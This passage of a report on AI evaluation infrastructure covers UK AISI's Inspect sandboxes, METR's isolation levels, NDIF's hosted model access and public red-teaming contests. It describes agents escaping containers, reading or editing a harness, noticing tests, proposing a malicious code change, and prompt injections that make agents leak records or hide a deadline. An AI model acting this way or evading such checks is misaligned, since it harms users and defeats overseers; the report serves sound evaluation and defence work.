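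6. The scorer checks whether the correct flag appears anywhere in the submitted answer, and Inspect saves the log.

Small settings can change the result a lot. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of finding the flag on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. With one attempt it passes 40% of the time. With three, the chance is

1 − (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.784, or about 78%

In practice, an agent's attempts are not independent, because it can see what it tried before. Still, one laboratory could report 40% and another 78% for the same model on the same puzzles if they allowed different numbers of attempts. Inspect keeps such settings in the task's code, so the second laboratory can at least copy them.

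Some answers can't be checked by matching an exact string, so a language model has to grade them. Unless the researcher names another grader, Inspect uses the model under test to grade its own answers. This is convenient for a first trial but a poor choice for a published comparison.

Researchers can use a companion package, Inspect Scout, to find out why a run failed. It uses a language model to read the finished transcripts and flag refusals, broken environments and signs that the tested model had detected the evaluation.

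### Why the harness stays outside the sandbox

In the capture-the-flag task, only the commands run inside the container. The model runs on its provider's computers or on the researcher's own, and Inspect runs in a separate process that passes messages between the model and the container. UK AISI calls this separation a distinguishing feature of its design.

The harness holds the correct answers, the log, the limits on messages and spending, and usually the credentials used to pay for the model. An agent under test should not be able to touch any of these. Keeping the harness outside the container where the agent's commands run therefore protects the evidence as well as the researcher's computer. If both ran in the same container, an agent with a command line might read the answers or edit the record of its actions.

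UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* also gives a practical reason for the arrangement. Because the harness only sends commands to the sandbox, a researcher can replace a container with a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) without changing most of the task.

The protection has gaps, because adding a sandbox to a task does not move the task's tools into it. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* explains that a tool's code runs in the harness's own process, and only the work it explicitly passes to the sandbox runs there. The standard command-line tool does pass its work to the sandbox, but a researcher's hastily written tool might not, and it could then reach the internet even if the container is sealed. Web search does not use the sandbox at all.

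The harness must also read the agent's output, which the agent might craft to exploit a bug in Inspect itself. UK AISI describes such attacks on Inspect's Python code as a possible future risk and says it is considering defences.

Inspect can also install a commercial coding agent, such as Claude Code, inside the sandbox and connect it to the model through a bridge. This lets researchers test the product people use, but the loop that controls tool calls then runs inside the sandbox, alongside the commands.

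### The toolkit and its three axes of isolation

UK AISI tests AI models on both arithmetic and hacking, so it needs more than one kind of sandbox. In August 2025 it released a toolkit of three plugins for Inspect, with a written protocol for choosing between levels of isolation.

The Docker plugin runs containers, usually on a single machine, and is the easiest to start with. The Kubernetes plugin runs them on a cluster of computers, starting and stopping containers as demand changes, and suits larger, more complicated environments. The Proxmox plugin runs full virtual machines, which UK AISI recommends for high-risk evaluations.

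The difference between a container and a virtual machine matters most for an agent that tries to escape. Ordinary containers on one computer share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so an agent that takes over the kernel controls the whole computer. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an agent that takes over that kernel still has to break through the software that runs the virtual machine.

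The protocol classifies isolation along three axes:

- Tooling: which tools the model can call, and whether it can execute code at all.
- Host: how well the sandbox prevents the model from escaping to, or compromising, the computer underneath.
- Network: which other systems the model can reach, including the internet.

Rating host protection and network isolation separately captures useful combinations that a single scale from "loose" to "tight" would hide. A model that can only search the web needs almost no host protection but has open network access. An agent that writes attack code needs strong host protection and runs on a machine with no network connection. UK AISI intends the protocol to help a technical lead and a senior person accountable for the risk decide jointly on each evaluation.

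### Choosing a level for two tasks

Two invented tasks illustrate what a sensible choice might look like. In the first, an agent must repair a bug in a small Python library for converting dates. In the second, researchers want to know whether a model with its safeguards switched off can break into a simulated company network of five machines and steal a file.

| Axis | Repairing the date library | Breaking into the company network |
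|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Command line, Python and a file editor | Command line and attack tools, no web search, a person approving risky steps |
| Host | An ordinary Docker container with limits on processor and memory | A virtual machine for each of the five computers and the attacker, on hardware that holds nothing else |
| Network | None, with the library's dependencies installed in advance | A private network joining the six machines, with no route out |

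The main danger in the first task is an accident, such as the agent deleting the wrong directory or starting a program that never ends. A container with resource limits deals with both, and a virtual machine would add overhead for little benefit. Cutting off internet access is worthwhile mostly because the agent might otherwise find the real repair online and copy it, which would make its score misleading.

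A researcher using this set-up can still give the agent internet access by accident. If she supplies no Docker Compose file (the file that describes a set of containers), Inspect generates one that blocks the network. If she writes her own, perhaps only to give the agent more memory, it replaces the generated file entirely, and Docker's default of allowing internet access applies. UK AISI tells users to add the network block to their own file, but the scores would not show that someone had forgotten to do so.

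The agent in the second task is supposed to attack computers, and may not distinguish the five targets from the machine that hosts them. UK AISI warns against relying on an account without administrator rights inside a container, because a capable model may gain those rights. In March 2026 the institute introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of containers. Virtual machines address host isolation but don't fix a badly configured network, and an agent with internet access can affect outside systems without escaping its virtual machine. In July 2026 an agent in one of the institute's own tests proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project.

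METR, a nonprofit organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has turned similar choices into two levels on Hawk, its own platform built on Inspect. METR's *Isolation Levels* calls them "standard" and "strict". At the standard level, the sandbox is usually an ordinary container and the task's author decides what it can reach. At the strict level:

- containers run without special privileges
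- the person running the evaluation decides about the network, and the task cannot widen that access
- a hardened layer separates the agent from the host's kernel.

If the platform cannot apply one of these controls, it does not start the evaluation. This is better than what happens in the Docker example above, where the evaluation runs normally with a control missing.

Even the strict level has an exception, because its hardened layers cannot give a container access to a graphics processor, the kind of chip used to train AI models. If a task needs one, the researcher can allow it, but that container then shares the host's kernel. Tests of whether agents can do AI research often need these chips, so some of the most sensitive evaluations may have to give up part of their isolation or run on separate machines.

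METR also warns that the sandbox's network rules don't affect tools that run on the model provider's servers, such as web search. It advises researchers to treat turning on such a tool as granting network access.

Somebody should check from inside the sandbox that its settings are in force. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox service that Amazon built for training coding agents. In one live check, all six sandboxes labelled to block internet access could still reach the internet, because the software that created them had not installed the rule. The same task file can also give different protection on different systems. METR notes that its guarantees for Kubernetes do not apply to Docker or to commercial cloud sandboxes.

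### Inspect Evals, the shared collection

A common harness saves more work if people also share the tests that run on it. Inspect Evals, a separate project from Inspect, is a public collection of ready-made evaluations. UK AISI founded it in 2024 with the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute, and Arcadia Impact, a British nonprofit. It held dozens of evaluations in fields such as coding, mathematics and cybersecurity when JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, presented it that November in *Announcing Inspect Evals*.

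Responsibility for the collection has since moved. Jay, its head of technology and standards, said in a forum comment that Arcadia Impact ran it under contract to the institute. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, now maintains it, according to Inspect Evals' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026).

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025), a paper on the collection's first eight months after publication, reports more than 70 evaluations. By May 2026 the collection had more than 120 benchmark implementations, containing over 200 tasks because one benchmark may include several. UK AISI advertises "200+ pre-built evaluations", which is probably the number of tasks. The figure of 120 is a better guide to how many different benchmarks are available.

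This growth caused trouble. Every evaluation lived in one package, so updating a software library for one could break another. The maintainers also reviewed every submission at length, which discouraged contributors. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that, to solve these problems, the maintainers have accepted no new evaluation code since 8 May 2026. Instead, contributors keep the code in their own public repository and submit a short file that points to one exact version of it.

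The maintainers of Inspect Evals review these submissions in stages. An automatic check, which nobody can waive, first confirms that the file has the right format, the repository is public, the stated version exists and the name is not already registered.

Claude (Anthropic's language model) then reads the code for any new or significantly changed entry. It checks that the tasks exist, that each has a dataset and a scorer, and that the description matches the code. It also looks for security problems, including code that steals credentials and tasks that would run a model's code without a sandbox. A failure blocks the submission, but the contributor can appeal and a human maintainer can overrule Claude. A reviewer contacts the evaluation's listed maintainers before merging the entry.

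These checks establish much less than the old review did. The maintainers used to expect published results for at least one leading model, so they could confirm that a new implementation gave similar numbers. Contributors to the register need not meet that standard. The maintainers plan to display quality information and let users judge. This seems a reasonable tradeoff for a larger collection, but an entry in the register is not evidence that the evaluation measures what its title describes.

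Changes to the older evaluations go through a stricter process. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* asks for tests of any significant change, a trial run on a few samples, and a new version number if the change could affect results. A language model reviews the change first, and then people review it. The maintainers now accept code only from contributors they have already approved. Anyone else can report a fault and upload the logs that show it.

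### METR's move from Vivaria, and other users

METR had earlier built its own equivalents. Its Task Standard was a common format for defining tasks, and Vivaria was the web application that ran them. Vivaria started an environment from a task definition and ran an agent inside it. Researchers could read every request to the model, comment on important moments and store the results in a database. METR published both, so other groups could write tasks in the same format.

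METR then chose Inspect for its own work. METR's *Vivaria* says that the old tool still works, but that METR is winding down new development on it and recommends Inspect for new projects. Some of the earlier work remains usable, and METR's current examples load tasks into Inspect through a package it calls a task bridge.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, also adopted Inspect after a three-month trial. It had already run tens of thousands of samples on its own framework. One reason it gave for switching, in *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, was that separate groups kept solving the same engineering problems. Apollo also wanted Inspect's secure agent sandboxes, which it thought would take months to build.

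UK AISI says it helped both organisations, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), adopt the toolkit's sandboxes. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reports more than 240 contributors to Inspect and quotes a METR engineer who calls it "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations. Other groups have also built tools on Inspect, such as Anthropic's Petri, which is used to test hypotheses about a model's alignment.

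METR and Apollo each gave up a working system they had built and switched to Inspect, which is the best evidence that Inspect is useful. Their switches are weaker evidence that results from different organisations are now comparable, because two groups can both use Inspect and still choose different prompts, limits, sandboxes and graders.

### The same task can give different scores

Two groups that run exactly the same task may get different results, because the machines and software it runs on also affect the score. Yan and colleagues measured this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. In each task, an agent must repair a fault so that the code passes a set of tests. Each task comes with a reference patch, a repair known to be correct, which should pass every time.

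Yan and colleagues graded these reference patches under several execution conditions. The verdicts on 15 of the 500 patches (3%) varied with the conditions, and 11 of those 15 changed when the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic. The comparison involved no model, so the differences came from the sandbox alone. Blocking the network is a precaution a careful researcher would take, but it could lower the score of an agent that reproduced all 500 reference patches by up to 2.2 percentage points.

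An effect of this size matters a good deal when two models' scores are a point apart, but hardly at all for testing whether a model can repair software. The comparison also covers only the grading of finished code. An agent works in the sandbox for many steps before that, and machines that are slow or short on resources can affect every one of them.

METR measured how fast a loop could start small programs one after another. It started about 35 a second on one of METR's most tightly locked virtual machines, which had half a processor, and about 410 a second on a less restricted version. Parallel work slowed much less. These figures are for speed, not scores, but an agent that has to build a large program within an hour could fail on the first machine and succeed on the second, so tighter isolation can make a model look less capable than it is.

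Software images, the templates from which containers start, cause a slower kind of drift. The name of Inspect's default image always points to the publisher's latest version, so a container built in March may differ from one built in September. A researcher can instead specify the image's digest, a fingerprint of its exact contents, to get the same software each time, but she then gets no security updates until she changes the digest.

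Yan and colleagues suggest checking, before using a task, that the reference patch passes and that an empty patch, which changes nothing, fails. The empty patch passed on two tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so an agent could have earned full marks for doing nothing. The check takes only about four to eight minutes of sandbox time per task. A program inside each grading sandbox also compares the actual network access, memory limit and other settings with the ones the researcher declared.

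### Public tasks and common faults

Later models may train on the tasks in Inspect Evals, as with any published test set. The register accepts only public repositories, so it cannot list private tests. Inspect works equally well with public and private tasks, so a user can check her set-up by comparing her results on public evaluations with other people's, then write private tasks in the same format for the measurements she cares about.

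Shared software can also spread a fault to everyone who uses it. UK AISI's changelog for Inspect includes a fix for long responses from Google's Gemini models, which had been stopping at the output limit for a single request. The changelog does not give the effect on scores, but a model that loses the end of a long answer will probably score too low in every laboratory that runs the faulty version. Two laboratories might then treat their matching scores as confirmation, even though the same bug affected both.

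If a command prints more than 10 megabytes, Inspect's built-in sandboxes by default keep only the end of the output and still report success. This behavior is documented, but a scorer that needs the beginning of the output could give the wrong grade without any error message.

The usual argument for shared tools, that more people find the faults and one correction reaches everyone, is persuasive for ordinary bugs. A private harness used by five people may contain just as many bugs, and nobody outside will notice them. But separate harnesses tend to have different bugs, so a surprising result that appears in two of them is less likely to be caused by a bug. This check becomes rarer as more organisations adopt Inspect. If a company or government intends to act on a result, it would be worth rerunning at least some of the samples on a harness that shares none of Inspect's code.

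## The National Deep Inference Fabric: many researchers on one hosted model

An Inspect log records everything a model wrote and did, but not the calculations that produced it. If a model declines to leak a password, the transcript may not show whether it would also decline in real work or only declined because it noticed the test. To look for the difference inside the model, researchers need white-box access, which means access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a particular text).

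Companies that sell access to closed models normally provide neither. Some developers publish their weights, but somebody still has to run the model. At the usual precision each parameter takes two bytes, so Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, needs

405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 GB

of memory on graphics processors (GPUs) before it reads a word. A high-end card of the kind many laboratories use holds 80 GB. The model therefore needs at least eleven of them, plus software to make them work as one, which is beyond most university groups.

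The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs such models for them. Northeastern University in Boston leads the project with a $9 million grant from the US National Science Foundation, according to the university's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*. The GPUs are part of Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, an open-source Python library, and send them to a model that NDIF has already loaded.

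### The models researchers study are far behind

To measure the problem, *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models. It recorded the largest model in each paper and that model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 61% used models that scored below 40%. The median public model was 2.7 times as large as the median model under study in 2019 and 2020, and this ratio grew to 10.3 by 2024.

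The survey doesn't establish why this gap exists. Researchers also choose small models because experiments on them are quicker and the results are easier to understand, and free access to a large model would not change that. Whatever the cause, the gap matters for safety research because a small model may not show the behaviour being studied. For example, researchers can't study evaluation awareness in a model that cannot tell a test from real work.

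### How an experiment reaches the model

A language model processes text in layers, each passing its output to the next. To study a model's internals, a researcher usually inserts code between two layers to read or change what passes between them. This is called an intervention. Ordinarily the researcher also has to run the whole model, but NNsight separates writing the intervention from running the model.

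Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example with Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model of the same family. The researcher gives the model two sentences to complete, one about the city where the Colosseum is and one about the city where the Louvre is. The model would normally complete the second with "Paris". The researcher copies the activation that the sixth layer outputs at the end of the word "Colosseum" and pastes it over the corresponding activation for "Louvre". The model now answers "Rome". This technique is called activation patching.

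In the design that the paper describes, the request goes through these steps:

1. The researcher's computer downloads an outline of the model, with the names and shapes of its layers but no weights. She writes the swap in Python against this outline, and NNsight records the operations without running them.
2. NNsight turns the recording into an intervention graph, a list of operations and the points where they connect to the model. It sends the graph to NDIF as text.
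3. NDIF puts the request in a queue for the right model. If the model is spread over several GPUs, each of them receives the whole graph.
4. The model processes both prompts. After the sixth layer, the server makes the swap, and the remaining layers continue with the altered activation.
5. The server removes the intervention and returns only the values she asked to save.

She can develop the experiment on a small model on her laptop and then run it on NDIF by adding `remote=True`.

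The graph has an exact definition. The model is a computation graph C = (V, A, E), where V is the set of values, A is the set of operations, and E is the set of arrows between them. The researcher's edit is a second graph, C′ = (V′, A′, E′). Two sets of arrows join them:

getters: G ⊆ V × A′

setters: S ⊆ V′ × A

A getter passes a value from the model to one of the researcher's operations, and a setter passes her result back to one of the model's operations. The combined graph must not contain a loop. She can read the sixth layer and write to the twentieth in one pass, but reading the twentieth and writing to the sixth takes two, because the twentieth layer's output depends on the sixth. NNsight lets her bundle both passes into one session, so the value passed between them stays on the server.

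### Measuring the effect of the swap

A change from "Paris" to "Rome" is a crude measure, because a swap may have a large effect without quite changing the answer. Researchers often use the difference between two logits, the raw scores that the model gives to possible next words:

D = logit(Rome) − logit(Paris)

Suppose the scores come out as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Prompt | Rome | Paris | D |
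|---|---|---|---|
| Louvre, unaltered | 12 | 18 | −6 |
| Colosseum, unaltered | 19 | 12 | 7 |
| Louvre, after the swap | 16 | 13 | 3 |

The swap moved D by 9, about 69% of the 13 that separates the two unaltered prompts. A difference of 3 means that the model now assigns Rome about 20 (e³) times the probability of Paris. The researcher can repeat the swap at every layer and every word to find where it has the most effect.

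The activation she moved was enough to change the answer, but it might represent either the city or only the building, with a later layer retrieving the city. One pair of landmarks is also weak evidence, so a real study would use many pairs.

A safety researcher could use the same method to study evaluation awareness. She would need two versions of the password task, one that the model treats as a test and one that it treats as real. If moving an activation from the real version to the test version made the model leak the password, its good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test. She could not learn this from the transcripts alone.

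### How users share one copy

NDIF keeps one copy of each loaded model, and in the paper's design users take turns. Each request gets its own pass through the model, and any intervention lasts only for that pass, so the next user gets the original model. On the server, users can train probes (simple classifiers that read activations) or small additions to a model, but they work with a copy of the parameters and cannot change the stored ones.

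Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested the queue with up to 100 simulated users, each of whom requested the output of one random layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, and response times became less predictable. They planned to combine several users' requests in a single pass, which should help. The simulated requests were all tiny, with prompts of at most 24 tokens (words or pieces of words). Real users also submit training jobs that take many passes, and the test did not measure how long other users would wait behind one.

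### What stops a user from running arbitrary code

NDIF runs each researcher's instructions on a shared machine, so it has to protect the model and its other users from that researcher, whereas Inspect's sandboxes protect the outside world from the model.

The intervention graph originally did much to make sharing a model safe. A request was a list of known mathematical operations, which is much harder to misuse than a program that can open files or contact other computers. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with Garçon, a tool Anthropic built for its own staff. Garçon lets researchers attach any code to a model, which makes sharing unsafe, so each user needs a separate copy.

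NDIF seems to have since given up some of this protection for convenience. As NDIF's *nnsight* explains, researchers now write ordinary Python, which runs in step with the model and waits for each layer to produce its output. This is easier to write, but it means that the server runs code from its users. According to the documentation NDIF publishes with the server software, if the operator has not set up a login system, the server trusts requests by default and runs their code in the same process as the model. Only some installations can run each untrusted request in a fresh process, and NDIF warns that this is "not a security boundary".

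These defaults are for people who run a private NDIF server, who are instructed in the documentation to set up authentication before letting anyone else in. The national service requires an account and a key, which should make an attack easier to trace but wouldn't prevent one. Code running in the model's process could in principle alter the weights, and the next user would get wrong results with no sign that anything had happened. Singh and colleagues warned about this kind of contamination between users. It is probably a worse risk than a stolen file, because the service's main product is evidence.

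### Speed

The paper's timings compare a researcher who loads a model on her own high-end machine with one who uses NDIF. Each patching run covers a batch of 32 sentences. OPT is an older family of open models.

| Model | Loading, own machine | Set-up, NDIF | One patching run, own machine | One patching run, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 1.2 s | 0.4 s | 0.07 s | 0.63 s |
| OPT 13B | 6.0 s | 0.4 s | 0.43 s | 0.77 s |
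| OPT 66B | 23.7 s | 0.4 s | 1.9 s | 2.7 s |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 s | 0.7 s | 2.0 s | 2.4 s |

NDIF saves researchers the time of loading a model, but each run is slower because the request travels over the network. For Llama 3.1 70B, it saves about 43 seconds of loading and adds about 0.4 seconds to each run, so after roughly 115 runs a researcher using her own machine has spent less time overall. For OPT 66B, this takes only about 28 runs. Bundling runs into one session would reduce the added time. Still, I would not choose NDIF for its speed if I already had the GPUs. The case for it is that many researchers don't have them.

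Sending the experiment to the model is also faster than sending the activations to the researcher. Petals, an earlier system, spreads a model over many volunteers' computers, and a researcher who wants to change an activation has to download it, edit it and send it back. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that NDIF and Petals were about equally fast at ordinary text processing, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching.

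### Models, users and safety research

NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell among the models it hosts. NDIF's *NNsight* adds DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Users can also request other open models, including snapshots from partway through training.

Memory limits how many of these models can run at once. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* describes one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four smaller A40s each. An H200 holds 141 GB, so the large machine has 1,128 GB. That is enough for either Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek-R1, which takes about 670 GB, but not both. NDIF labels these two "warm" and the smaller Llama models "hot", which probably means the large ones have to load when somebody requests them. If so, the quick start shown in the timings doesn't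 apply to the models researchers are least able to run themselves.

The best-known models on these lists are also getting old. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. NDIF has made much larger models available to academics, but these models are still some way behind the newest ones.

NDIF reports users at more than 100 universities and laboratories, over 110 published papers and a chat forum with more than 1,200 members. None of these figures counts the people who run experiments on the service. The papers include work that used only the NNsight library. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, anyone in the world can run that library on their own hardware, but the publicly funded GPUs are for researchers and teachers with a US affiliation or collaborator.

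The total also doesn't separate safety research from other work on how models function. In one of the paper's demonstrations, which is at least close to safety research, activating three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B makes it reverse the meaning of its answer, producing "lie" instead of "truth". This is far from a study of deception, but such a study would use the same tools. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues caution that these tools could also help people find and exploit a model's weaknesses. Anyone with enough hardware can already do this to an open-weight model, so NDIF adds to the risk mainly by removing the cost of the hardware.

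### Sharing machines instead of a model

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, supports safety researchers with a compute cluster of 80 A100 GPUs. It shares machines, as supercomputing centres traditionally do. Each research group loads whatever model it wants onto some of the GPUs and has them to itself until its job ends.

This is wasteful if many groups want to study the same large model. Assuming the cards are the 80 GB version, each copy of Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eleven, so seven groups would fill the cluster with identical copies. The GPUs would also sit idle whenever a group stopped to think about its results. On NDIF, all seven groups could share one copy, and a request may occupy it for less than a second.

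However, a group with its own GPUs can also retrain an entire model, for example to give it a hidden bad habit and see whether an auditing method finds it, or run agents in containers for days. NDIF suits large numbers of short experiments on a model that nobody needs to change permanently. A funder that wants to support safety research in general probably needs to pay for both NDIF and dedicated GPUs.

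### Closed models are missing

NDIF's main limitation is that it cannot host the most capable closed models, because their developers don't release the weights. Outside researchers can study those models only through whatever access each developer gives them. A result from Llama 3.1 may show that a method works, but someone would have to repeat the experiment on a closed model to find out whether the result holds there.

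In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (2024), David Bau, who leads NDIF, argued that hosted access could be a compromise between keeping a model secret and publishing its weights. A developer can't recall published weights, even if people use the model to make abusive images, as happened with the image generator Stable Diffusion. With a hosted model, researchers could examine the internals without holding a copy. Companies that did not trust each other could use a neutral host, and Bau suggested that the same arrangement could later serve for safety audits.

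A company's obvious worry is that somebody would download the weights bit by bit. Bau proposes limiting how much data can leave the server. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2,000 GB. If all users together could download 5 GB a day (an invented figure), copying the model would take 400 days, and the host should notice long before then.

Such a limit would also constrain honest researchers. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each of which produces 16,384 numbers per token. At two bytes each, saving all of them for one 1,000-token transcript would take about 4 GB, most of the daily allowance shared by all users. Bau expects researchers to do their analysis on the server and download only the results, as with the logit difference above. That seems workable for most experiments, though it makes the security of user-submitted code even more important.

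Download limits would not protect everything a company wants to keep secret. NNsight first gives the researcher an outline of the model, including the number and size of its layers, which developers of closed models often refuse to disclose. A company would have to either reveal these details or hide parts of the outline, which would make some experiments impossible. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that companies could technically offer this kind of access and have encouraged them to do so, but the models that NDIF advertises all have published weights. Anthropic had built Garçon for its own researchers by 2021, so the remaining obstacles are probably more commercial than technical.

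## Public red-teaming competitions: DEF CON and the Gray Swan agent challenge

A developer may let outsiders attack its model even if it won't let them look inside it. Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave so that its developers learn of weaknesses before somebody exploits them. Developers usually give this work to a small team of employees or contractors. In a public competition, the organizers instead put the models on a website and offer prizes to anyone who can break them.

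A small team eventually runs out of ideas, since its members tend to have similar training and know the same tricks. Thousands of strangers will try things the team would never think of, and the exercise is still useful even if most attempts fail. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that real attackers keep adapting to the defence they face. Contestants who want the prize money do too, but a fixed list of old attacks can't, so a model that resists the whole list may look safer than it is.

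### Fifty minutes each at DEF CON

The first large public red-teaming competition took place in August 2023 at DEF CON 31, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the convention's AI Village ran the Generative Red Team Challenge with SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied models, and Scale AI built the single platform contestants used to access them.

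*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that each contestant had 50 minutes and a choice of 21 tasks, an average of less than two and a half minutes per task for anyone who attempted them all. The tasks covered false information, privacy and harm to society. The winners received a graphics card.

*Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* reports 2,244 people, 17,469 conversations and 164,208 messages, or about eight conversations per person and nine messages per conversation. SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states, so the participants were probably more varied than a typical security team. These numbers measure effort, but they don't show how many serious flaws anyone found or whether a company fixed any of them.

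CyberScoop concluded that the event exposed wide gaps in the models' safety systems and showed how hard it would be to build a red-teaming industry. Humane Intelligence's researchers called their 2024 transparency report on the exercise a preliminary exploration, and *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024) reports their warning that public red-teaming cannot replace other safety measures. The contest tested only text, for example, when companies were already building models for images, audio and video.

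*Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that open questions remained about how to do red-teaming and what it can do for safety. It also describes how the contest changed. The first event rewarded one-off prompts that drew bad output from several models. In 2024 the organisers focused instead on a single model and the process of reporting its flaws, and every contestant used Inspect, the UK institute's open-source harness. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* adds that contestants had to find flaws missing from the model card, the document in which a developer states what a model is for and how it performs.

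Looking for flaws that contradict the documentation seems an improvement, because such a flaw gives the developer something specific to correct. By 2023 it was well known that a clever prompt could make a chatbot say something it shouldn't, so one more example taught the developer little.

### Agents with a policy to keep

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs the Arena, a permanent website for red-teaming contests. It held an agent challenge there from 8 March to 6 April 2025. UK AISI and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored the challenge. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 22 models from eight developers, including some models that had not yet been released.

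The organisers wrote 44 scenarios by hand. Each placed an agent in a fictional setting with a job, some simulated tools and a written policy, and gave the contestant a goal that would break the policy. In one, the agent is a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records. Its policy allows it to open only the current user's record, and the contestant wins by obtaining somebody else's. In another, the agent sells insulin under a legal limit of $35 a vial, and the contestant must get it to sell at least 1,250 vials for $350 or more each.

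The written policy makes judging easier because whether the clerk opened the wrong record is a matter of fact, while at DEF CON people could disagree about whether an answer was harmful.

Contestants could attack by talking to the agent directly or by indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a log file. They didn't know which model they were attacking. New scenarios were released in four weekly waves. An automated judge gave a quick verdict on each submission, and contestants could appeal to experts from UK AISI and its American counterpart.

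The organisers split $171,800 in prizes between several leaderboards, which rewarded the total number of successes, speed, and being first to break a model. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts and produced more than 62,000 confirmed violations, at less than $3 in prize money each. Every model repeatedly broke its policy on every kind of targeted behaviour.

### One contest, several success rates

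The simplest success rate divides violations by attempts:

62,000 ÷ 1,800,000 = 0.034, or 3.4%

Other figures for the same contest are also correct, and they look very different.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 3.4% | Violations per attempt, over all models |
| 1.47% to 6.49% | Attack success rates of individual models, from the most to the least robust |
| 12.7% | Violations per user session, on average |
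| 100% | Share of the targeted behaviours on which each model failed at least once |

The range for individual models comes from Gray Swan's own write-up. The session rate is higher than the attempt rate, presumably because one session can contain several attempts. It also combines two routes with very different results, as indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct chat in 5.7%. In the conference talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou put the rate at one violation in every 25 chats, or 4%.

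A headline that gives a success rate without the denominator is close to useless. A buyer comparing two models needs a rate per attempt under equal conditions. Someone deciding whether to let an agent handle medical records with no other protection should probably look at the 100% figure.

Repeated attempts also improve an attacker's odds. If each attempt independently had a 3.4% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once about 30% of the time with ten attempts and 97% of the time with 100, by the same arithmetic as in the capture-the-flag example.

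In practice, success rates rise more slowly with repeated attempts than they would if each attempt were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark had a 4.7% success rate against Opus 4.5 with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Independent attempts would have given 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The gap is probably due to differences between scenarios. A model may be weak in some and very solid in others, where even 100 attempts add little to the first.

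### What ordinary users would meet

None of these percentages is the chance that an agent will betray its user on a given day. That also depends on how often anybody attacks it:

expected hijackings = items read × share that carry an attack × success rate per attack

Suppose an agent reads 1,000 emails and web pages a day, and one in 10,000 contains an injection. Both numbers are invented, and no competition could supply the second, because in a competition everyone is attacking. With the 3.4% rate, the user could expect

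1,000 × 0.0001 × 0.034 = 0.0034 hijackings a day

or about one every 290 days. That sounds tolerable for one person. A company running 10,000 such agents would have 34 a day.

The 3.4% in this formula could itself be too high or too low. Contestants have advantages that a criminal usually lacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the next Arena contest, in which contestants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The organisers had also asked developers to switch off any filters they had put around their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn.

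That is fair regarding what the attacker knows, but the rate averages everybody's attempts, including beginners' first guesses and experiments that were unlikely to work. A criminal would send only the version that had worked before. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had originally beaten, at least half succeeded again. Putting 50% into the formula instead of 3.4% gives one hijacking every 20 days.

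### Later rounds and newer models

This second contest dealt only with indirect injection and was harder because the attack had to make the agent do something harmful without leaving any sign of it in the agent's final reply, which is often all a user reads. In one scenario, the attack had to make an email-sorting agent hide an urgent contract deadline. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and in most scenarios a language model also scored the reply for concealment.

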